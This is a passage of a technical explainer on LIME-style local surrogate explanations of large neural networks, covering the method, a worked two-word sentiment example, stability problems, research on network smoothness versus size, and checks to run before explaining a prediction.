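# Local surrogate explanations of overparametrised black-box models: how they are made and how they fail

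## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation is an account of a single prediction by a machine-learning model. To produce one, an analyst makes many altered versions of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a small, readable model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The analyst then presents the small model's weights as the reasons for the prediction. If a classifier labels a patient's record "flu", the explanation might show "sneeze" and "headache" with positive weights and "no fatigue" with a negative one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), still the best-known method of this kind. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January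 2025.

The black box is the model being explained, which the analyst queries for outputs without using its internals. The term describes how the model is treated, so a network whose weights are all public is still a black box to a method that only sends it inputs and reads its outputs. LIME is such a method, so it is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any classifier. The small readable model is called the local surrogate, or in some papers the local induced model.

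Local surrogate explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are made after the network is trained and leave it unchanged. The reader sees only a second, smaller model, not the network itself. Ante hoc methods build the explanation into the model during design or training. Some models, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few columns, are readable as they are and need no second model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, class most current techniques as post hoc and warn that their explanations may not follow the true rationale of the prediction.

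A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local one covers a single prediction. A feature that matters a great deal in one may hardly matter in the other. A model small enough to read is too simple to reproduce a complicated function everywhere, so a local surrogate approximates the function only near one input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) make this case for LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. Short straight segments can follow a curve that no single straight line fits, and the hope is that something similar holds for networks.

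The networks being explained are usually overparametrised, meaning they have far more free parameters than the task or the number of training examples requires. *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models* (Maratea and Ferone, 2021) defines the overparametrisation ratio as $O = E / C(\lambda)$, where $E$ is the number of free parameters in the model and $C(\lambda)$ is the smallest number that can represent the problem to within a tolerance $\lambda$. A model is overparametrised when $O$ is much larger than 1. Nobody knows $C(\lambda)$ for most real tasks, so the ratio can rarely be calculated, but $E$ alone gives an idea of the scale. The image classifier Inception, a common test case in the early LIME papers, has about 23 million parameters, and the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Maratea and Ferone put the limit of what a person can usefully take in at around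 a hundred parameters. The next section covers whether a surrogate of that size can match such a network even near one input.

A local surrogate is trained on the network's outputs rather than the correct answers, so it is a model of the network and not of the world. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation would be absurd as a statement about atheism, but it described the classifier correctly. It was also useful, since the same classifier reached only 57.3% accuracy on web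 pages about the two subjects.

A surrogate is meant to describe the network, so it should reproduce the network's mistakes. Maratea and Ferone count it as a "wrong explanation" when the surrogate learns from neighbouring points that the network has mislabelled, but the explanation is wrong only if it is meant to describe the problem itself.

### LIME, step by step

The procedure starts with the interpretable features, the units of the explanation, which can differ from the quantities the network computes with. A text classifier may work on vectors of numbers that encode words, but the explanation refers to whether each word is present. For images, the usual features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For tables, the usual features are based on bins. LIME cuts each numerical column at its quartiles by default, and the feature is whether a value falls in the same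 bin as the explained input's value.

The next step is to create the altered inputs. For text, LIME chooses how many distinct words to delete, uniformly at random between one and all of them, then chooses which ones at random. Deleting "good" removes every occurrence of it (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For images, LIME greys out superpixels. Each altered input is represented both as a real text or image that the network can accept and as a row of ones and zeros that records which features were kept.

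LIME then queries the network on every altered input and records the output. For a classifier, this is the probability of one chosen class, so each class gets its own explanation. The documentation of lime, the Python library that implements the method, lists defaults of 5,000 queries for a table row and 1,000 for an image; the text version also uses 5,000. These queries take up most of the time needed to produce an explanation. In 2016, an explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and around ten minutes for Inception.

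Each altered input also receives a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. For text, the library measures distance between the rows of ones and zeros, so the weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out. Deleting "not" from a review therefore lowers the weight exactly as much as deleting "the". With the default settings, their formula gives a text that has lost half its distinct words about half the weight of the original, and a text that has lost all of them about 0.0003 of it.

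Last comes the regression. LIME looks for the weighted sum of features whose outputs lie closest to the network's, with near misses on heavily weighted inputs counting for more than misses far away. The whole method fits in three formulas:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{(z,\,z') \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

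$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the input to explain, and $f$ is the black box, so $f(x)$ is the prediction in question.
- $z$ is an altered input in the form the network accepts, and $z'$ is the same altered input as a row of ones (feature kept) and zeros (feature removed).
- $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of all the altered inputs, each in both forms.
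- $G$ is the family of readable models under consideration, and $g$ is one member of it. In LIME $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, a weighted sum with coefficients $w$, to which the library adds an intercept.
- $D$ is a distance, typically cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images.
- $\sigma$ is the neighbourhood width. A large $\sigma$ lets distant altered inputs count almost fully, and a small one shuts them out.
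- $\pi_x(z)$ is the resulting weight of an altered input, between 0 and 1.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the weighted sum of squared gaps between network and surrogate.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. In the 2016 paper it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is simply the maximum length of the explanation.
- $\xi(x)$ is the winner, the surrogate that minimises the total.

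Searching every set of $K$ features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the search by choosing $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit those $K$ features by weighted least squares. The library now uses ridge regression by default, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 altered inputs and a few dozen words, the penalty has little effect, so the result is close to plain weighted least squares.

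The library returns an intercept and a list of features sorted by the size of their coefficients. It also reports the surrogate's prediction for the explained input and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The prediction and $R^2$ help in judging fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's within the neighbourhood, but people tend to look only at the list.

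### A two-word example

The procedure works well for very simple models. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of altered inputs grows, LIME's coefficient for that word approaches 1 and the coefficients for all other words approach 0. Difficulties begin when words change each other's effect, which can happen with only two words.

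Take a network that scores the sentiment of a text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and let the text to explain be "not good". There are only four versions of it, so the analyst can query all of them and has no need to sample. Give the four equal weight and fit a line by least squares. The coefficient of a word is then the average score of the versions that contain it minus the average score of those that lack it:

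- "not": (0.5 + 0.3)/2 − (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3
- "good": (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1

The line has to pass through the average score of 0.55 when each word is "half present", so the intercept is 0.55 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.65.

| Text | Network's score | Surrogate's score | Network minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
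| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| "not good" | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The surrogate misses every score by 0.15, including the one it is meant to explain, and its $R^2$ is about 0.53. Its coefficients are a bigger problem than these errors. Adding "good" to "not" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, yet "good" has a coefficient of +0.1, which any reader will take to mean that the word raised this text's score. The coefficient is the average of two effects, +0.4 when "good" appears without "not" and −0.2 when it appears with "not", and only the second applies to this text.

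This happens because a weighted sum gives "good" a single weight, while the word's effect in the network depends on whether "not" is present. It isn't due to an arithmetic mistake or an unlucky sample. An exact formula, 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.6 × not × good, needs a term for the pair. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the explained input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

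This failure comes from the explainer, not from overparametrisation. The "network" here is a table with four entries, and any model that produced those four scores, however small, would get the same explanation.

Equal weights are a simplification. LIME's sampler would produce the empty text half the time and each single word a quarter of the time. Distance weights would change the coefficients again (see the section on neighbourhood width).

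### Kernel SHAP and Anchors

Kernel SHAP runs the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically and derived weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when it is added to the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. An altered input that keeps $k$ of $M$ features gets the weight $(M-1)\,/\,\bigl[\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)\bigr]$. This is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $M$, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on the empty and full inputs. On the two-word text, with deletion standing for absence, the coefficients are again −0.3 and +0.1, but the intercept is now 0.5, so the sum is exactly 0.3,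 the network's score. However, on "not" alone and on "good" alone, the surrogate is now off by 0.3, twice as much as the equally weighted line, and "good" still has a positive coefficient.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, replaces LIME's linear model with a rule. The paper starts from a case much like the one above, in which LIME gave "not" a positive weight when explaining a sentiment network's prediction for one sentence. In a second sentence "not" had no such effect, and the first explanation did not show where it stopped applying. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input meets and under which the network gives the same answer for altered inputs with at least a set probability, 0.95 in the paper. For that network, "not" together with "bad" anchored a positive prediction, and "not" together with "good" a negative one. The search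 adds one condition at a time, querying the network until it can establish with enough confidence that the rule is precise enough, and it favours rules that apply to many altered inputs (their coverage). A rule can capture the joint effect of a pair of words, but it gives no information about texts that fail its conditions, and inputs near the decision boundary may need long rules.

### Three kinds of stability

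Local surrogate explanations can disagree with one another. Knab and colleagues use one term, the "stability issue", for instability from small changes to the input, random sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model. They add that a reader of the explanation cannot tell which of these sources is responsible. That is a good reason to name the sources separately and test for them one at a time.

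Seed stability is how closely explanations of the same input and the same network agree when only the random draw of altered inputs changes. The two-word text has perfect seed stability because all four versions went into the fit. A review with 30 distinct words has over a billion versions, and LIME samples only 5,000 of them, so the coefficients vary with the draw. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but in 2021 Maratea and Ferone listed differing results from consecutive runs among its main drawbacks. The library lets the user fix the random seed, which makes two runs identical but only hides the coefficients' dependence on the draw.

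Input stability is agreement between the explanations of two nearly identical inputs, such as a review and the same review with one word swapped for a synonym. It may be low because the inputs are near the boundary between two classes, where the network's own behaviour changes quickly, or because the surrogates differ even though the network behaves similarly on both inputs.

Retraining stability is agreement between explanations of the same input from separately trained, equally accurate networks. A second sentiment network might match the first on three of the four versions but score "good" at 0.6 instead of 0.9. Both networks classify "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, so they would score the same on a test of those two phrases. The equally weighted fit to the second network gives "not" a coefficient of −0.15 and "good" a coefficient of −0.05, so "good" counts against the text,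 whereas it counted in favour in the explanation of the first network. Drawing more altered inputs could not remove this disagreement, because each fit already used all four versions.

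## Judging whether a large network is simple near one input

The linear surrogate failed on "not good" because no weighted sum could reproduce the four scores. A network with millions of parameters could behave in a far more complicated way around every input. Maratea and Ferone argue that it probably does, and that local surrogates therefore suit such networks badly. If they are right, overparametrisation itself causes many bad explanations, and a high parameter count alone would be reason to avoid local surrogates.

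### The argument from parameter counts

Maratea and Ferone define the intrinsic dimension of the problem a network has to solve, $C(\lambda)$, as the fewest parameters that suffice at tolerance $\lambda$. A stricter tolerance never lowers $C(\lambda)$. They call a model's parameter count $E$ its expressive power, and the model can meet the tolerance only if $E \ge C(\lambda)$.

A problem that is complicated overall usually has areas where it is simple. For an area $d_i$ of the input space, the local intrinsic dimension $C_i(\lambda)$ is the smallest number of parameters that can represent the problem there. It rises and falls from area to area without any regular pattern. The surrogate's expressive power $E_s$ has to stay low enough for a person to read the result, and nothing ties it to $C_i(\lambda)$. Wherever

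$$E_s < C_i(\lambda)$$

the surrogate misses the tolerance even locally, and Maratea and Ferone consider this more likely the more complex the network is. The remedy is to shrink the area, or to split it and fit a surrogate to each part. In the worst case, a very weak surrogate of a hugely complex network is valid only in areas so small that each is a single point. Such an explanation would be true of one patient's record and of no other record, however similar. They conclude that anyone who wants to know whether simplification is possible must estimate the problem's intrinsic dimension.

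The function $f(x) = ax^2$ shows the trade-off between area and tolerance. The best straight line through it on the interval from $-r$ to $r$ is off by at most $ar^2/2$, so a tolerance of $\lambda$ allows a half-width of $r = \sqrt{2\lambda/a}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this is about 0.32 for $a = 1$ and about 0.03 for $a = 100$. Both functions have one parameter, so the difference in width comes from their curvature, not from the number of parameters.

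Parameter count measures what a network could represent, which may be far more than what it does represent. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs, two layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and no activation functions between the layers has about two million weights, but they multiply out to a single weighted sum with 1,000 coefficients. A linear surrogate with those coefficients matches the network everywhere. Activation functions prevent the network from reducing to one weighted sum over the whole input space, but it may still do so near one input.

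The inequality also compares the surrogate with the complexity of the problem, $C_i(\lambda)$, but the surrogate has to match the network, as Maratea and Ferone say elsewhere in the paper. Either the problem or the network can be the more complex of the two. Telling Christian from atheist messages is a subtle task, but the newsgroup classifier in the previous section relied on the word "Posting", a very simple rule. A network may also fit a complicated function around a few mislabelled training examples in an area where the problem is easy. Estimating the intrinsic dimension of the problem would mislead the analyst in both cases.

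The argument still holds when the network is complicated near the input, because a weak surrogate will then misrepresent it. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) adds that the resulting gap between explanations can be arbitrarily large, and that networks that behave differently can end up with the same explanation. Whether large networks are more complicated near their inputs has to be measured.

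### How large the linear regions are

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes a neuron's input on if it is above a threshold and outputs zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to one weighted sum plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, within which the network's raw output is exactly linear. The last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities, is nonlinear, so the class probability is not linear even within a region.

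So the single-point worst case hardly arises for a ReLU network, since almost every input lies inside a region of some size. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, worked out how much room there is. The distance from an input $x$ to the nearest boundary is

$$\min_{\text{neurons } z} \frac{|z(x) - b_z|}{\lVert \nabla z(x) \rVert}$$

where $z(x)$ is the signal arriving at a neuron, $b_z$ is its threshold and $\nabla z(x)$ is the rate at which the signal changes as the input changes. The neuron closest to switching sets the distance.

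Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised network with $N$ neurons, the number of regions that a straight line crosses grows in proportion to $N$, and the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by $N$. Some networks can have far smaller regions. One with only $3n+4$ neurons can produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, but Hanin and Rolnick found that adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the average distance stayed between roughly $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training.

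For a very small network with 192 neurons, that means a distance between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, more than a hundred times as far. Greying out a superpixel usually moves it farther still. LIME's altered inputs therefore nearly always land in different linear regions from the explained input, so the network's exact linearity around that input doesn't help the surrogate.

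*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick (2019), counts activation regions, the sets of inputs that switch the same neurons on. A linear region consists of one or more of these. For $N$ neurons and $k$ input dimensions, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^k/k!$, where $T$ is a constant that does not depend on depth. On flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick counted about $N^2/2$ regions before training, which would be about 1,800 for 60 neurons and 7,200 for 120. Training changed the count little, even on tasks where the network had to memorise. The growth is far from exponential, but the regions do shrink as networks get bigger, so Maratea and Ferone would have a good case if region size were all that mattered.

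However, neighbouring regions may have almost the same slope. A polygon with 1,000 sides has much shorter sides than a hexagon, and it is also much closer to a smooth curve, because it turns so little at each corner. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether something like this happens in trained networks. Their measure, absolute deviation, takes a straight path between two inputs, draws a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends, and adds up the gap between the line and the actual outputs along the way:

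$$\int_{\pi} \lvert f(x) - a(x) \rvert \, dx$$

Here $\pi$ is the path, $f$ is the network and $a$ is the straight line. The networks were ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20% of the labels deliberately scrambled. The density of linear regions rose steadily with width. Absolute deviation also rose at first, but it fell again once the networks were large enough to fit every training example. The widest networks were therefore closer to a straight line than those of intermediate width, even though they had more linear regions.

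This is close to what a linear surrogate needs, since absolute deviation is the error of a linear approximation. But it concerns gradual blends of two photographs, which are a gentler change than painting part of a photograph grey.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the density of linear regions near real data, which they call local complexity. They proved that it sets an upper limit on how much the output varies over the data, and that networks whose internal representations have few dimensions tend to have lower local complexity. They also replicated earlier experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped late in training. Two networks with the same architecture, and so the same number of parameters, may therefore differ in how simple they are near an input because one trained for longer.

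### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical reason to think that size could help. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied the Lipschitz constant of a model, which is the steepest slope it has anywhere. Suppose there are $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions with noisy labels, and a model with $p$ parameters whose training error is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ by some margin $\epsilon$. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

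$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, but its steepest slope must be of order $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping the slope below a fixed constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many. The parameters that seem grossly excessive are therefore needed to fit the data smoothly.

The proof starts with one fixed function whose slope never exceeds $L$. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that in high dimensions such a function barely varies over typical inputs. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, among others. The function's chance of matching $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of models with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ separate functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about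 $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. That chance is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which is equivalent to the law's bound that $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with real data, in a passage they call highly speculative. They estimated from it that a smooth, accurate model for MNIST needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. In earlier experiments by others, networks trained to resist small perturbations became accurate at between $2 \times 10^5$ and $3 \times 10^6$ parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the networks that people had trained for robustness on it had $10^8$ to $10^9$.

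The law shows that a network needs many parameters to be smooth, but it does not show that having many parameters is enough, and a billion-parameter network can still be jagged.

The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so a small network might be nearly flat around the input the analyst cares about. Slope is also different from curvature, since the function $100x$ is steep but a linear surrogate reproduces it perfectly. A low slope helps only in a weak sense. If the slope never exceeds $L$, the output changes by at most $Lr$ within a distance $r$, so even a constant surrogate would be faithful to within $Lr$, though it would give no reasons for the output.

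Later theorems extended the law to more cases without changing its direction. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about how the inputs are distributed. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further kinds of data, including examples that depend on one another, and models with several outputs. It also restates the original bound with its constants, giving a slope of at least $(\epsilon/512)\sqrt{nd/(cQ)}$, where $c$ is a constant from the isoperimetry assumption and $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, plus a smaller term. With $d = 784$, as many parameters as examples, $c = 1$ and $\epsilon$ at its maximum of 1, the guaranteed slope is below $28/512$, or about 0.055. On data scaled to be one unit across, with outputs between −1 and 1, any useful classifier is steeper than that. The law describes how slope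 scales with size, but it cannot certify any particular network.

### Smoothness measured against size

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested whether large trained networks actually are smoother. They trained convolutional image networks at widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10, again with 20% of the labels scrambled, and on the harder CIFAR-100 with its labels intact. At each training image, they measured how fast the loss (the network's error on that image) changes with the input, and how fast that rate changes. The second quantity is a curvature, so it bears directly on whether a line will fit.

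Both quantities peaked at the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network first fits every training example, and fell quickly beyond it. The same pattern held over larger volumes around each image, which the experimenters explored with chains of increasingly strong alterations. It also held for ResNets trained with more common methods, although the loss became much more sharply curved in the largest volumes. This exception matters because surrogates work over volumes of this kind.

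A flat loss is weak evidence that a network is simple near an input. When the network is almost certain of the label it trained on, the loss is near zero and cannot change much, even if the raw scores change a lot. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) measures the slope of the network's output instead. In convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers, the average slope at the training points rose until the interpolation threshold and fell afterwards. An upper bound on the slope over the whole input space followed the same curve.

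In these measurements, networks do not become steadily more complicated near their data as parameters are added. Surrogates probably work worst on medium-sized networks, those just large enough to memorise the training set. The evidence comes from networks for small images, and the measurements are averages around training examples, so they are a poor guide to one awkward patient record. The next section covers how networks behave on images with grey patches, where training hardly constrains them.

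Smoothness also doesn't show that a network's predictions are correct. In the 2022 experiments on scrambled labels, the largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a wide area around each mislabelled image. When Gamba and colleagues scrambled all the labels, the large networks had test accuracy close to chance but were still smoother than those at the threshold.

### LIME on language models of different sizes

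These studies measured networks, not explanations. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) ran LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model used for classification, ranging from 22 million to 304 million parameters. In two of the three tasks, MNLI and e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, CoS-e, it answers common-sense questions with five possible answers each.

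For 100 examples from each task, Heyen and colleagues scored LIME's explanations in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the words LIME ranks highest, averaged over deletions of the top 10%, 30% and 50%. A large drop means the model depended on those words. Plausibility is the overlap between LIME's top words and the words people highlighted as important, as a share of the words in either set.

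| Task and measure | Smallest | Small | Base | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| MNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| e-SNLI, accuracy | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| e-SNLI, overlap with people | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e, accuracy | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.378 |
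| CoS-e, comprehensiveness | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| CoS-e, overlap with people | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on every task, which suggests that LIME's explanations became more faithful as model size increased. I would not rely on this result for MNLI, where the gain of 0.038 is about as large as its sampling error.

On CoS-e the gain of 0.087 is about three times the sampling error, so it is probably real, but it may not mean the explanations are better. The probability cannot drop by more than its starting value, so a model that starts out more confident can show a bigger drop from an equally good explanation.

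As model size increased, accuracy improved but the overlap between LIME's explanations and the words people picked did not. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility does not show whether the model relied on the highlighted words, so it doesn't follow, as they inferred, that LIME's explanations match the model's internal process less well as size increases. A larger model may get more answers right by using words that people wouldn't pick, and LIME may be identifying those words correctly. *ICE* (2026) supports the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness with other explanation methods. On e-SNLI, agreement with people and faithfulness were uncorrelated in each of three language models (every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value).

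Comprehensiveness also has a problem on these tasks. If the correct answer is "neither", deleting words usually leaves two sentences that are still unrelated, so the prediction stays the same however good the explanation was. Heyen and colleagues found lower scores for these pairs. Neither measure assesses how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's in the neighbourhood, so the study does not show whether the larger versions were any less linear there.

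Its largest model is also more than 500 times smaller than GPT-3. For image models, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for larger models, but it tested heat maps from other methods and again measured quality by agreement with human annotation. People do fit local surrogates to generative language models, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) lists two methods for this, MExGen and gSMILE. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes surrogates of this general kind as effective, and gives their main drawback as the computation needed to fit a new one for every example.

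*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a purely linear map, with a relative error of around one in a million. The method fixes certain input-dependent parts of the network at the values they take for one text, and what remains is linear. Those parts take different values for a different text, so the map changes. Even an exact match at one input is therefore no evidence about the inputs around it, and the map is very nearly the single-point explanation that Maratea and Ferone warned about. The network's ordinary gradient fails to reproduce the output in the same test, but this isn't evidence against local surrogates, because the test leaves out the intercept that a surrogate would have.

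### Checks before explaining

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a network is simple near one input, so the analyst has to examine the network around that input. Most of this examination takes a few hundred queries, compared with the 5,000 that LIME sends by default for a text.

**Change in the gradient.** If the network is linear near the input, its gradient is the same at nearby points. An analyst with access to gradients can compute one at $x$ and one at $x + \delta u$ for several small realistic alterations $u$, and divide each difference by $\delta$. Gamba and colleagues built their curvature measure from such differences, but they used the gradient of the loss, whereas an explanation needs the gradient of the output. The gradient is constant inside each linear region of a ReLU network, so too small a step would make any ReLU network look linear.

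Without gradients, three queries per direction are enough:

$$f(x + \delta u) + f(x - \delta u) - 2f(x)$$

The three-query formula gives zero for a linear function. Half its value is the average amount by which the network's outputs at the two ends depart from a straight line through the middle, which the analyst can compare directly with the error they are willing to accept. A simpler test is whether doubling the step doubles the change in output. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) found this kind of proportional growth for small random perturbations in a synthetic network. The doubling test can be misleading, however, because the function $|x|$ passes it at $x = 0$ despite having a sharp corner there, which the three-query formula detects.

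Words don't come in small steps, so for text the equivalent is to delete two words separately and together. For "not good" this gives

$$f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{good}) - f(\text{not}) + f(\text{empty}) = 0.3 - 0.9 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.6$$

which is exactly the coefficient of the missing pair term in the previous section. A value near zero would have meant that a weighted sum could handle the two words. A text with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs, so testing all of them takes 466 queries. This finds only effects between two words at a time, and only close to the full text.

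The **distance to the decision boundary** is the size of the smallest change that makes the network switch class. For a text, this may be the number of words that must be deleted. "Not good" is one word from the boundary, since deleting "not" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9. LIME deletes about half the words on average, so much of its sample for such a text can lie on the other side of the boundary. For images, random changes give a larger distance than a deliberate search, because they seldom hit the few directions in which a tiny step flips the class. The distance found with random changes is a better guide to what LIME's sample will contain, while the distance found by searching is a better guide to how fragile the prediction is.

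A linear surrogate can work near a decision boundary if the boundary is roughly straight within the neighbourhood, but it may fit poorly if the boundary bends there. For example, if deleting any one of several unrelated words flips the class, and deleting two of them flips it back, no weighted sum will reproduce the pattern. Maratea and Ferone point out that inputs near a boundary are often the ones people most want explained.

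**Confidence and accuracy in the area.** The analyst should check how much the network's probabilities vary over the altered inputs. If they all lie between 0.98 and 0.99, almost any surrogate will be close to them, and the ranking of features will rest on differences of a hundredth or less. If they vary widely, a close fit is harder to achieve. To measure accuracy, the analyst needs labelled examples that resemble the explained input and that the network did not train on. High confidence is not evidence enough, because large networks confidently repeat wrong labels around mislabelled images. If the network is often wrong in the area, the surrogate may describe its errors well, which is useful for debugging but dangerous as advice to a patient. If the analyst finds only two or three similar examples, the local accuracy is unknown.

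## Choosing the features and making the altered inputs

Once the checks suggest that a simple surrogate could work, the analyst has to choose the interpretable features and decide what it means to remove one. Many people leave both choices to the software's defaults, but either can change the explanation completely.

In the text "not good", the word "good" had a coefficient of +0.1 when each word was a separate feature. An analyst who treats "not good" as one phrase has only two versions to query, the full text with a score of 0.3 and the empty text with 0.5, so the phrase gets a coefficient of −0.2. This removes the misleading positive weight without changing the network or the text, but the explanation no longer separates the two words. Sokol and Flach (2020) say in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of features defines the question that the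 explanation answers.

### Neighbours in one space and strangers in the other

A surrogate is supposed to describe the network near one input, but "near" can mean different things for the interpretable features and for the original features, the numbers the network takes in. Maratea and Ferone distinguish four cases according to how much the two sets overlap.

| Overlap | Example | Effect on neighbours |
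|---|---|---|
| None | Superpixels, for a network that takes in pixels | Neighbours in one space need not be neighbours in the other |
| Partial | Some original columns plus a new rating by an expert | Whichever features dominate the distance decide who the neighbours are |
| Interpretable features are some of the original ones | The ten readable columns of a table with 200 | Records that match on the ten may differ on the other 190 |
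| Complete | A table in which every column is readable | The neighbours are the same, but nothing has become simpler |

For text and images, it is easier to get back from a point in the interpretable space to an input for the network than Maratea and Ferone suggest. They say that, in the case without overlap, there is no unique or easy way to do this. But Sokol and Flach point out that once the analyst has fixed the fill colour, each row of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one altered image. The problem with distances remains. Greying out a large, bright segment changes far more pixels than greying out a small, dull one, but LIME counts both as one missing feature.

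Binned tables have a sharper form of the same problem. Suppose a column has bins for values under 5, from 5 to 7, and above 7, and the explained record has the value 6.9. A record with 5.1 counts as identical on this feature, while a record with 7.1 counts as different, although it is nine times closer. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that any two records that fall into the same bins on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical records on either side of a bin boundary can get very different ones. Input stability can therefore fail at a boundary even where the network's behaviour changes smoothly. The surrogate also makes the same prediction for every record that falls into the same bins, so it can't match the network on all of them unless the network's output is constant there.

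### Image segments

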